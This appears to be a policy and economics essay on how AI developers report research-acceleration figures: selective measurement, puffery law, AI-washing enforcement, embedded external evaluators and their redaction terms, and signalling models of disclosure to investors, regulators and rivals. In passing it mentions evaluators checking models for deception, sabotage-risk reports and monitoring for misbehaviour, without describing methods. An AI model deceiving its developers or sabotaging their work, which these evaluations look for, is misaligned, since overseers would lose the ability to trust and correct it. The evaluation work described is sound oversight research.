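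A developer that chooses which measure to publish can exaggerate without stating anything false. Suppose its true progress acceleration is 1.5 and it has five equally reasonable ways to measure it, each with an independent error of typically 0.3 in either direction. The highest of the five results will be about 1.85 on average. A reader who knows that the developer chose from five measures can subtract 0.35, but a reader who thinks it had only one will believe 1.85.

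The reported figure also depends on which average a company chooses. In one Anthropic survey of heavy users, the median respondent reported an uplift of 2, but the mean was above 3 because a few people gave very high answers. A company could truthfully publish either as its staff's average estimate. The choice of comparison group can also change an estimate, as when METR's figure for Anthropic fell once METR included other developers' models.

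Companies seem to be similarly selective when they write about AI more generally. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,800 announcements about AI that listed American companies filed with the SEC. About two thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided bad news. Some of the companies may have had no bad news to report, so this does not show how much they concealed.

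A developer can limit this problem by choosing its measure before it knows the result and publishing the same measure every time. If it doesn't, readers need to know what else it measured.

### Puffery

Under American law, companies are generally not liable for what courts call puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. The main rule against securities fraud covers only material statements, those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important.

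In *Raab v. General Physics* (1993), a company told shareholders that one of its divisions was poised to keep growing well into the future. A federal appeals court found this too vague to affect the share price. In *Eisenstadt v. Centel* (1997), a telephone company put itself up for sale and described the auction favourably, although it attracted few bids. Another appeals court ruled for the company, reasoning that investors expect a seller to sound optimistic. This reasoning resembles Crawford and Sobel's argument that audiences discount what a biased sender tells them.

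Vague words do not always protect a company, however. In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), directors had called the price offered to shareholders in a merger "high" and "fair". The Supreme Court held that such words can be grounds for a claim if the directors did not believe them and the price was unfair. In *Novak v. Kasaks* (2000), an appeals court let a case proceed against a clothing retailer that had said its inventory was under control, allegedly while its managers knew otherwise. The appeals court that covers California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, held in *In re Quality Systems* (2017) that general optimism can be misleading if it concerns a specific part of the business that the speaker knows is doing badly.

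In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion may be misleading if the company leaves out facts about the opinion's basis that a reasonable investor would expect to know. Suppose a developer told investors it believed that AI had quadrupled its researchers' productivity, but did not mention an internal trial in which AI multiplied productivity by 1.5. The developer could be liable even if its managers trusted the survey behind the claim more than the trial.

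A court would probably treat "meaningfully accelerating" as puffery unless the developer's own data showed little or no gain. But it could check a stated share of AI-written code against the company's records. Precise claims therefore carry more legal risk, which gives a cautious developer a reason to be vague. That risk also makes precise claims somewhat more credible, because a developer that invents a figure may have to defend it in court.

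### Enforcement over exaggerated AI claims

Regulators and prosecutors have acted mainly against companies that misrepresented what their AI did or whether they used it at all, a practice often called AI washing. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC a combined $400,000 to settle charges over false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC acted against Presto Automation, a listed company that sold an AI system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order-takers, but most orders still required human help. The SEC did not fine the company, citing its cooperation and poor finances.

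In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, who had raised more than $40 million from private investors. They alleged that he claimed AI completed more than 90% of purchases without human help, when the true rate was effectively zero and contractors did the work. Claims to investors can have legal consequences even when the company is not publicly listed.

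One Federal Trade Commission case did concern the size of a measured effect. In 2025 the agency, which protects consumers, acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent tests had put its accuracy on ordinary text at 53%.

Investors also sue companies. Strauss and colleagues cite a count of 7 class actions over misleading statements about AI in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in part of 2025. They note that American securities regulation has so far dealt with AI mostly through this kind of enforcement, and they want the SEC to add specific reporting rules.

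These cases would deter a developer from inventing a speedup but do less to deter it from exaggerating a real one. Workado's accuracy claim was easy to test, but a developer that reported an uplift of 4 could defend the figure by pointing to its survey and its definition of uplift. Suppose an exaggeration added $1 billion to a developer's value and the chance that anyone would prove it was 5%. The penalty would have to exceed $20 billion for the expected loss to outweigh the gain. Executives may fear prosecution more than their companies fear fines, but prosecutors would still have to show that the executives knew the figure was wrong.

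### Turning talk into verifiable information

A claim can be verified when it is precise enough to be wrong and someone other than the developer can look for evidence against it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test specific claims by developers and publish whether the evidence supports them, as auditors do in other industries. Apollo, an evaluator that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, designed this approach for safety claims, but it would also suit claims about speedups.

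For example, a developer could claim that its models had improved twice as fast over the past year as in a stated earlier period. It would name the benchmarks, the models and the method before the evaluator began. The evaluator could then inspect the test records, rerun some tests and look at results the developer had left out. Labour uplift would be harder to verify, because an evaluator could confirm that a survey was fair but not that its answer was correct.

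An evaluator needs more than access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) quotes Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter too. The evaluator must also be free to publish unfavourable findings. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR made no changes it considered problematic, but warned readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight.

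### The terms for evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a six-person METR team access similar to an employee's. The team works in Anthropic's offices and uses company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions, but EconoTimes reports that it can require some redactions.

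OpenAI followed in November, reaching agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies model behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that analyses the internal workings of models). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets common rules, which let the company redact confidential information and ask evaluators to delay publication. The terms differ between evaluators.

| Evaluator and developer | Access | What the developer can keep unpublished |
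|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with access similar to an employee's | Some sensitive information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training records and monitoring data | Confidential evidence, and staff remarks that OpenAI will not formally confirm |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal evaluations | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |

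Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Formal confirmation could make a remark more credible, because OpenAI would have to stand behind it. But the requirement also lets OpenAI keep an awkward remark private if Apollo has no other evidence. Apollo can still report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

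Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI granted or refused. It will also give its full, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one group outside the project can compare the public report with the evidence.

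The ban on publishing results about internal models would be a serious obstacle to verifying a speedup, since those models provide the clearest evidence of whether progress has accelerated. OpenAI's first assessments deal with alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) and safeguards, and none is meant to measure research speedups. METR, for example, is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

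Evaluators have different sources of money. METR runs on donations and gets free use of models from the companies it works with. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says it expects the two companies to each invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. An evaluator with that much at stake has a reason to avoid offending its client. Anthropic also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

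### When to believe a conclusion without its evidence

Readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic cannot see most of the evidence behind its conclusion. How much they should believe the conclusion depends mainly on how likely METR would have been to publish it if it were false.

Suppose readers think a developer's claim has a 50% chance of being true. An evaluator confirms 90% of true claims and mistakenly confirms 10% of false ones. After a confirmation, readers should put the chance at 90%, even if they see none of the evidence. If the evaluator is eager to please and confirms half of all false claims, the chance should be only 64%.

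A veto does not make a published confirmation less believable if there is only one evaluator and the veto does not influence its judgment, though the public loses the unfavourable reports. If the developer can instead use three such evaluators and publish only a favourable report, a false claim has a 27% chance of getting at least one confirmation. Readers who know this should put the chance that a confirmed claim is true at 79%, while readers who don't will still put it at 90%.

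Announcing an assessment before it begins, as Transluce and Apollo did, makes it harder to hide a bad result. If the evaluator never reported, readers who knew that a veto was the only possible reason should put the chance that the claim was true at 10%. In practice an evaluator might also fail to report because it ran out of time or lacked access, so its right to explain what happened matters.

Redactions are less worrying if the evaluator has seen the missing material and can describe its importance. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is an example. Anthropic had argued in the report that two of its models posed little risk of sabotaging its work or causing a catastrophe in some other way, and it asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had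 balanced them fairly against the public interest, and whether the missing material affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

The redactions were small, and Anthropic marked each one where it occurred. METR thought they were justified because the details would plausibly have helped competitors or people seeking to misuse the models. Two redactions mattered to METR's assessment, and it asked Anthropic to summarise them in the public version. Readers could then see which conclusions depended on information they could not check. For example, METR relied partly on redacted information when it agreed that the findings also applied to a slightly newer model.

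Readers have to take much more of the 2026 assessment on trust, since the redactions were far more extensive. METR did publicly disagree with Anthropic about the early warning threshold, which makes it less likely that METR simply repeated what Anthropic wanted. But the disagreement was modest, since METR still agreed that the risk was low, and investors may have welcomed a high speedup figure.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too closely connected to Anthropic to act as its auditor. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access. METR discloses the social ties, which helps readers allow for them but does not remove them. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators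 test if an AI model is safe*, reports wider doubts about whether evaluators are independent and their methods good enough.

Even if METR were independent, it could make honest mistakes in reading ambiguous evidence. A second evaluator with different funding and no close ties to Anthropic could examine the same evidence and publish its own estimate. Anthropic could allow this without revealing the details to its rivals, and agreement between the two evaluators would be much stronger evidence than METR's judgment alone.

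## One statement read by investors, rivals and regulators

A developer cannot choose who reads a public statement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how AI is speeding up the company's research and presents this as information the public needs for a democratic debate about AI, but investors and rivals could read it too. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) covered the figures alongside a call from OpenAI's chief scientist for a slowdown, which gave readers reasons both to invest in the company and to restrict it.

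### How a second audience changes what people can believe

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies claims that nobody can check. To apply its model, suppose a developer's research is either fast or slow, and only the developer knows which. Investors will provide more money if they think the research is fast, but a regulator will restrict the developer if it thinks the same. The extra money is worth 30 to a fast developer and 10 to a slow one, because a slow developer would soon disappoint its investors. Either would lose 20 if restricted.

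In private, the developer could not credibly tell either audience anything, because it would always tell investors that it was fast and the regulator that it was slow. In public, it has to make the same claim to both. A fast developer that says it is fast gains 30 and loses 20, which is better than claiming to be slow and getting nothing. A slow developer would gain only 10 by claiming to be fast and would lose 20, so it says it is slow. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, because the temptations to lie to the two audiences offset each other.

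More generally, let *v* be what the developer gains by telling one audience the truth instead of a lie, and *w* what it gains by telling the other the truth. It can speak credibly to one audience in private if its gain from that audience is at least zero whether it is fast or slow. It can speak credibly in public if *v* + *w* is at least zero in both states. In the example, the sum is 10 in both states. But if a fast developer lost 35 from restrictions, it would also claim to be slow, so nobody could believe the claim. A fast developer probably has more to lose from restrictions, so mutual discipline is less likely in practice than the example suggests.

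A second audience can also destroy credibility. Farrell and Gibbons describe a firm that would be honest with investors in private but would always try to discourage a potential competitor. If investors matter more to the firm, it tells the truth in public and the competitor learns from it. If the competitor matters more, investors can't trust the firm's public claims either, so it has to speak to them privately. Farrell and Gibbons call this loss of public credibility subversion.

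In their model, a sender that would be honest with each audience in private would also be honest in public. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) found exceptions when the sender can be one of three types instead of two.

The developer may still prefer to say nothing. Suppose everyone initially puts the chance that the developer is fast at 50%. Investors provide the extra money if the chance is above 30%, while the regulator acts only above 70%. By staying silent, the developer gets the money and avoids the restrictions. A fast developer ends up with 30 instead of the 10 it would get by disclosing, and a slow one with 10 instead of nothing. Silence is no longer best for both once the regulator is worried enough to act without further information, because a slow developer then gains by disclosing.

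In *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988) reach a related result for firms whose choice of financing reveals information to both investors and competitors. The reasonable outcomes are those that maximize the firm's expected gross profit, taking the competitor's response into account.

Du, Li and Xu (2026), in *Going Public*, are more favourable to public messages. They find that when a project goes ahead only if enough parties agree, public messages can achieve anything private ones can. A developer seeking approval for a data centre might be in this position. But the result doesn't cover a rival that can respond without anyone's agreement.

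In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (2010), Battaglini and Makarov tested Farrell and Gibbons's predictions on 48 Princeton students, who played for small sums. Each sender knew which of two states was true and sent a message to one receiver or to two at once. A truth-telling rate of 50% means the messages carry no information.

| Predicted effect of speaking in public | Truthful messages in private, to each receiver | Truthful messages in public |
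|---|---|---|
| Honest in private and in public | 97% and 96% | 100% |
| One receiver keeps the sender honest with the other | 96% and 72% | 92% |
| Mutual discipline | 43% and 63% | 94% |
| Subversion | 97% and 72% | 80% |
| Honest in neither | 72% and 63% | 56% |

Senders changed their behaviour in the predicted direction, although under subversion they were more honest than the theory predicts. Receivers adjusted less well. When one receiver kept the sender honest with the other, the receiver whose interests conflicted with the sender's acted on the message only 17% of the time, even though 92% of messages were true. These receivers seem to have considered only their own conflict with the sender, not the other receiver's influence. Such mistakes became rarer with practice. A regulator could make the same mistake by dismissing a developer's claim as self-serving when investors had given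 the developer a good reason to be honest.

### A rival that decides whether to attack

If a developer can prove its figures, it only has to decide whether to publish them. Alfred Wagenhofer's 1990 model of this decision adds a rival to the audience of investors. *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent* (Suijs, 1999) presents a simple form of the model. Investors value the firm at whatever they believe it is worth. The rival attacks if it believes the firm's value has reached some threshold, and an attack costs the firm a fixed amount. For an AI developer, an attack might mean that a competitor moves staff and chips into automating its own research.

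The earlier example, in which the weakest and strongest developers both stayed silent, fits this model if the rival attacks once a developer's valuation reaches 80. Investors value silent developers at 43, so the rival has no reason to attack them.

But if an attack costs less than about 57, the best developers will publish. The average value of the silent group then falls, so others publish too, until every developer has published. Even when an attack costs more, all developers may still publish if investors and the rival interpret silence harshly enough. In Wagenhofer's model, therefore, a strong developer might hide good news but won't necessarily do so.

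Complete silence is never stable in this model. If the average developer is too weak to provoke an attack, a developer just below the threshold can publish safely and raise its price. If the average developer is strong enough to provoke one, silence gives no protection, so the best developer gains by publishing. The leading AI developers may already be in the second case, since they are competing to automate research whether or not their rivals publish figures.

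Suijs shows that adding a fixed cost of publishing can change this. Suppose publishing costs 10, an attack reduces a developer's value by 40, and the rival attacks developers it values at 60 or more. The publishing cost alone would stop only developers worth less than 20 from publishing, and the threat of attack alone would stop none. Together they can stop every developer. If no developer publishes, investors value each at 50 and the rival does not attack. A developer worth just under 60 would be left with just under 50 if it published, and one worth 100 would be left with 50 after the publishing cost and the attack, so neither gains by publishing.

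### Safety warnings that also signal progress

A developer can also reveal progress without publishing a measure of it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview, then unreleased, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and began helping defenders fix the flaws. Rivals also learned from the announcement that Anthropic had a model that could find such flaws. Neowin reported the response of OpenAI's chief executive in *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*.

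*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) notes that public records do not show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release plans. The evidence that developers respond to news of each other's progress is clearer in mathematics. OpenAI said it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

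Ding models a developer that may find verifiable evidence that its AI is dangerous. If the developer finds such evidence, it can warn the public or stay silent. A warning proves the danger but does not directly show how far the developer's research has advanced. A rival sees whether there is a warning, then keeps to its planned pace or accelerates.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Probability that a developer with a dangerous finding is advanced | 0.6 |
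| *u* | Rival's belief that the developer is advanced at which accelerating just becomes worthwhile | 0.5 |
| *K*<sub>H</sub> | Loss to an advanced developer if the rival accelerates | 4 |
| *K*<sub>L</sub> | Loss to any other developer if the rival accelerates | 2 |
| *b* | Benefit to the developer of warning, including the reduced risk of an accident and any reward | 4 |
| *C* | Highest possible cost of preparing a warning, with costs spread evenly from 0 | 10 |
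| *x* | Probability that the rival accelerates after a warning | Determined by the model |

An advanced developer has reached a technical milestone but could still lose its lead, so it suffers more than other developers if the rival accelerates. Each developer warns if the benefit covers both its own cost of preparing the warning and the expected loss from the rival's response. Among developers with a dangerous finding, the share that warn is therefore (*b* − *K*<sub>H</sub>*x*)/*C* for advanced developers and (*b* − *K*<sub>L</sub>*x*)/*C* for the others.

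If the rival never accelerated, both groups would warn equally often, and 60% of warnings would come from advanced developers. The rival would then want to accelerate. If it always accelerated, the loss of 4 would cancel out an advanced developer's benefit, so only the others would warn and the rival would have no reason to accelerate. In the stable outcome, exactly half of warnings come from advanced developers, which leaves the rival indifferent:

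0.6 × (4 − 4*x*)/10 = 0.4 × (4 − 2*x*)/10, which gives *x* = 0.5

The rival accelerates after half of the warnings. Advanced developers warn 20% of the time and other developers warn 30% of the time, even though both groups have equally good evidence of danger.

Ding's general result is that the rival never accelerates if *q* is no greater than *u*. Otherwise it accelerates with probability:

*x* = *b* / [*K*<sub>H</sub> + (1 − *q*)*u*(*K*<sub>H</sub> − *K*<sub>L</sub>)/(*q* − *u*)], up to a maximum of 1

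The term in square brackets is 8 in the example. If the benefit of warning rises to 5, perhaps because a government offers a reward, the rival accelerates after 62.5% of warnings. Advanced developers now warn 25% of the time and the others 37.5%. The rival's belief after a warning is still 0.5. The higher benefit leads more of the advanced developers to warn, which would raise that belief, but the rival then accelerates more often until enough of them stop warning.

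Someone who checked only the warnings' accuracy and how advanced their senders were would therefore see no change, even though competition had intensified. The belief stays exactly constant only because there is one rival with a known threshold. Ding finds that if the rival's cost of accelerating is uncertain, the belief rises a little as the benefit grows, but warnings and acceleration both still increase.

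An outcome in which nobody warns is also possible if the benefit is no greater than *K*<sub>L</sub>. It persists if the rival would assume that any warning came from an advanced developer. Ding considers this assumption implausible, because a less advanced developer would gain more by warning.

A warning can make an accident less likely even if it speeds up a rival. If a developer warns only to prevent an accident that would also harm itself, it will do so only when it expects the protection to outweigh the extra danger from the rival. If it also stands to gain a large outside reward for warning, it may warn even when the rival's response makes an accident more likely overall.

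### Adding a confidential channel

Now suppose the developer can also report its finding to defenders through a channel that the rival cannot see. Preparing the report costs the same, but it reaches fewer defenders, so the benefit is 3.5 instead of 4. An advanced developer will give up that 0.5 only if the rival's response to a public warning would cost it at least as much. The rival must therefore accelerate with a probability that makes the two channels equally attractive:

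4*x* = 0.5, which gives *x* = 0.125

If the rival accelerated more often than this, every advanced developer that reported would do so confidentially. Public warnings would then come only from less advanced developers, which have less to lose and always use the public channel, so the rival could safely ignore those warnings. If the rival accelerated less often, the advanced developers that reported would all do so publicly, and the rival would want to accelerate more.

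| | Public warnings only, benefit 4 | Public warnings only, benefit 5 | Confidential channel added, public benefit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced developers that warn publicly | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Advanced developers that report confidentially | None | None | 10% |
| Other developers that warn publicly | 30% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Rival's belief after a public warning | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Public warnings after which the rival accelerates | 50% | 62.5% | 12.5% |

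Raising the benefit to 5 produces as many public warnings as adding the confidential channel, but the rival accelerates a fifth as often with the channel. The channel also brings in confidential reports that the rival never sees. In Ding's own example, which uses different numbers, the rival accelerates after 61% of public warnings without a channel and 8% with one.

If the confidential channel is worth less than 2 in this example, nobody uses it and nothing changes. The channel also has to be secure, because Ding assumes the rival never learns of a confidential report. A reward that applies equally to both channels increases reporting without making the rival more likely to accelerate after a warning, because the difference between their benefits stays the same.

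### From hazard warnings to speedup figures

Ding leaves out direct evidence of progress to isolate what a rival can infer from a warning. A speedup figure is such evidence. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026), covers measures of code, experiments and model capability, so a rival has much less to infer.

If a verified figure shows exactly how advanced a developer is, the rival will accelerate after every high figure and never after a low one. With a benefit of 4 and a loss of 4, an advanced developer would never publish, while 40% of the others would. This is close to Wagenhofer's model, in which the rival reacts to the disclosed value itself. Real speedup figures, like METR's estimate for Anthropic, are much less exact, so a rival would still have to judge how advanced the developer was.

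A speedup figure also doesn't confirm a danger, which is the part of a warning that discourages the rival. In Ding's model, a confirmed danger makes rushing riskier, so the rival must be more confident of progress before it will accelerate. In his numerical example, the rival must believe progress is at least 60% likely, but the threshold would be only 30% without the confirmed danger. A rival would therefore need less evidence of progress to respond to a speedup figure than to a warning.

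A rival would also learn more from silence about speedups than from silence in Ding's example, where most developers have no dangerous finding to disclose. Nearly every developer has some evidence about its speedup. Suppose 40% of developers are advanced and never publish, while 40% of the others publish. About 53% of the silent developers are then advanced. If the rival accelerates whenever it thinks a developer is at least 50% likely to be advanced, it will accelerate after silence too, and the advanced developers will have gained nothing by hiding their figures.

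The largest change is that advanced developers gain more than others from publishing, because investors pay more for a larger speedup. In Ding's model, a warning is worth the same to both kinds of developer, because defenders can fix a flaw however advanced its discoverer is. If publishing were worth 9 to an advanced developer and 1 to the others, half of the advanced developers and 10% of the others would publish even if the rival always accelerated in response. This would reverse the result that advanced developers disclose less.

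Evidence from ordinary companies suggests that this reversal is realistic. Zhou (2025), in *Signaling Long-Term Information Using Short-Term Forecasts*, summarises research showing that firms with better long-term prospects are more likely to issue short-term earnings forecasts. Whether a firm issued a forecast predicted its performance for up to three years, even after accounting for current results. The link was weaker when new competitors were more likely to enter, which fits the idea that strong firms then had more reason to stay quiet. An AI developer raising money might behave like these firms, but one that needed no money and feared a close rival would be more like the developers in Ding's model. The incentives would change again if the developer's lead were so large that revealing it made the rival give up.

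Fewer developers would probably use a confidential channel to report speedup figures than to report safety warnings. A confidential warning still lets defenders fix software, but a speedup figure that only a regulator sees doesn't raise the developer's share price. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests a compromise in which developers first give auditors and regulators sensitive information about how their internal models relate to public ones, then publish it after a short delay. For a speedup figure, the delay would have to last until a rival could no longer gain much by responding, and investors would have to wait just as long to see it.

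Anthropic's redactions in the METR assessment made the company's methods harder for a rival to copy. But in Ding's model, a rival decides whether to accelerate based on what it believes about the developer's progress, and it can get most of the information it needs to decide from the published estimate.

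## Announcing progress during a research race

When a developer announces a research milestone, a rival learns that the goal is reachable, which encourages it to compete, but also that someone else is closer, which discourages it. Economists who study research races allow for both responses. Ding's model of safety warnings covers only leads that a rival can still close, so news of progress always encourages the rival in that model.

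Suppose a rival can spend 30 to compete for a prize of 100. It thinks the leader's route has a 50% chance of working and that, if the route works, the rival would win half the time. Its expected winnings are 25, less than the 30 it would spend, so it stays out. The leader then announces a milestone that proves the route works. The rival now enters if its chance of winning is above 30%. That chance might be 40% if the leader is only slightly ahead, in which case the rival enters, or 20% if the leader is far ahead, in which case it stays out.

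The announcement doesn't help the leader against this rival in either case, because the rival would have stayed out even if the leader had said nothing. An announcement can deter only a rival that would otherwise compete. If the rival had been 80% sure that the route worked, it would have expected to win 40 and entered. A milestone that cut its chance of winning to 20% would then have driven it out.

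Proof that a route works encourages a rival less if the rival was already confident that it would. A milestone in automating research should therefore encourage the leading AI developers less than smaller ones, because the leaders are probably more confident already.

### How hard a rival tries

Real rivals also choose how much effort to put in. Kocourek's *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (2021) models two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. More effort brings the next breakthrough sooner, but the cost rises with the square of the effort. A firm can prove that it has made its first breakthrough without revealing how, but it can't prove that it hasn't made one.

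The table applies Kocourek's equations to the case where each firm can see the other's progress and neither discounts the future. It sets a firm's effort at the start of the race to 100.

| | Rival has not made its first breakthrough | Rival has made its first breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Firm has not made its first breakthrough | 100 | 70 |
| Firm has made its first breakthrough | 106 | 186 |

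When a rival makes a breakthrough, a firm still looking for its first cuts its effort by 30%. A firm that already has one raises its effort by about 75%, because the two firms are now level and close to the prize.

A firm that cannot see its rival's progress takes a risk by announcing its own. It also puts itself at a disadvantage, because the rival learns how far it has got and will never reveal its own breakthrough in return. Kocourek finds that a firm announces at once only if research is so difficult that the rival will probably stay behind for a long time. If research is easy, neither firm announces. If the difficulty is intermediate, each firm would prefer the other to announce first, so both wait for an unpredictable time. AI developers that are only a few months apart are therefore likely to be reluctant to announce their progress, unless they have another reason to.

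Kocourek assumes that both firms know the goal is reachable. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, study two firms that do not know whether the first of two stages is solvable. Each firm pays for research until it solves the stage or quits. A firm that announces a solution collects a reward, which it has to share if its rival has also solved the stage. The rival can then use the solution, and both firms start work on the second stage.

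In this model, a firm's silence discourages its rival. Suppose each firm starts out 50% sure that the first stage is solvable, and would take a year on average to solve it if it is. After a year without success, a firm's own failure would lower its confidence to 27%. If it also knew that its rival would have announced a solution, and had heard nothing, its confidence would fall to 12%. Song and Zhao find that a firm announces an early solution and takes the reward, but hides a later one, hoping that its rival is about to quit. They also discuss an earlier model by Choi, in which firms cannot hide success and one firm's success always benefits the other by showing that the first stage is not too difficult.

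Ding summarises two working papers from 2026 on the same choice. Kocourek and Kováč work out when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing. Shao and co-authors study milestones that show both that a goal is feasible and that the leader has moved further ahead, as in the prize example. They find that firms disclose a milestone when the news discourages rivals more than it encourages them.

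### Showing commitment and blocking patents

Gill's *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (2004; final version 2008) models a leader that has an intermediate result and must decide whether to pay to develop it. The follower may doubt that the leader will continue. Publishing the result shows that the leader intends to, because a firm that had given up would gain nothing by publishing. But it also lets the follower partly catch up.

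Suppose results are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, development costs 0.4, and each firm keeps 60% of its product's value if both finish. Under Gill's formula, a follower that knows the leader is continuing should quit if its own result is below one third. If it thinks the leader has dropped out, it should continue whatever its result. The table shows how often publication would make the follower quit.

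| Share of the gap that publication closes | Leader publishes a result of 0.5 | Leader publishes a result of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 28% |
| 50% | 17% | 0% |

The better result deters the follower less because the follower learns more from it. When Gill also allows for what the follower infers from silence, the leader's choice depends on costs and competition. With weak competition and moderate costs, the leader abandons poor results and publishes promising ones, but keeps the best secret unless they would help the follower very little. If costs are low, it publishes nothing, because the follower would continue anyway. If costs are high, it may publish every result it decides to develop.

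When competition is strong and costs are moderate, the leader never publishes, because the follower already assumes that the leader will continue. The leading AI developers are probably closest to this case. Few people doubt that OpenAI and Anthropic will keep trying to automate research, so neither needs a speedup figure to prove its commitment. Boeing had more to prove when it announced its 7E7 airliner, one of Gill's examples, because a manufacturer can drop a planned aircraft before spending most of the money.

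Publication can also change what a rival has to achieve, because a patent requires an improvement on what is already public. Baker and Mezzetti's 2005 model of patent races assumes that publishing a partial result raises this standard and so lengthens the race. According to an abstract for *Disclosure and Investment as Strategies in the Patent Race*, apparently an earlier version of the paper, a firm that is behind may publish to gain time to catch up, while a leader may publish because a longer race costs more, which can discourage weaker rivals. Gill cites Baker and Mezzetti's calculation that one in six patents issued to IBM from 1996 to 2001 cited IBM's own earlier disclosures.

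This motive hardly applies to a speedup figure, which does not describe an invention. A developer could publish its methods of automating research to stop rivals from patenting them, but this would also give rivals the methods.

### Evidence from drug development

Drug companies also do research in stages and can choose whether to publicise some of their interim results. *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (2024) uses data on individual drug projects to study how companies respond when a competitor reports interim success. Companies invested less in the same therapeutic area if the competitor was strong, and more if it was weak. The prize example would predict this, since a weak competitor's success shows that a treatment is feasible without making the race look hopeless.

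Kao (2025) found in *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* that companies became 13% less likely to report their clinical trial results after a competitor's drug won approval. This fits Kocourek's model, which predicts that a firm will keep quiet once its rival has revealed a success. However, the companies might also have reported less because they had less to gain from publicising a drug that now faced an approved competitor.

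*Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) studied a 2007 US law that required drug developers to publish detailed trial results. Companies then suspended more projects and started fewer new ones. But the published results included failures, so companies may have been avoiding treatments that did not work rather than competitors that were too far ahead.

Announcing progress probably deters rivals less in AI than in drug development. A drug patent can keep competitors out for years, so a company that expects to finish second has good reason to stop. AI developers have often caught up with one another within months, and the second to reach a capability can still sell it.

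### How a speedup changes the race

A milestone gives a developer a fixed head start, but a speedup keeps adding to its lead until rivals work as fast. Suppose a developer is six months ahead and starts to improve its models twice as fast, while its rival continues at the old pace. After a year, the developer is 18 months ahead, measured in progress at the old pace. If the rival matches its speed after six months, the lead stops growing at 12 months. If an announcement prompts the rival to match it after three months, the lead stops growing at nine months.

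Announcing a research speedup strengthens both of the rival's possible responses. A rival that cannot match the speedup has more reason to give up, because it will keep falling further behind. A rival that can match it will do all its later research faster, so it gains more than it would from reproducing a single result. In the prize example, a rival that never expects to match the leader's speed might put its chance of winning at 20% and stay out. If it expects to match that speed within three months, it might put its chance at 40% and enter.

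*Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) comes closest to modelling progress announcements during a race. In the model, firms divide resources between developing a product directly and looking for a technology that would speed up its development. A firm that finds the technology can disclose it or keep it secret, and very large rewards for winning discourage disclosure. This implies that AI developers expecting enormous profits from getting ahead will guard their methods closely. However, a headline speedup figure reveals much less than disclosing the technology does in the model.

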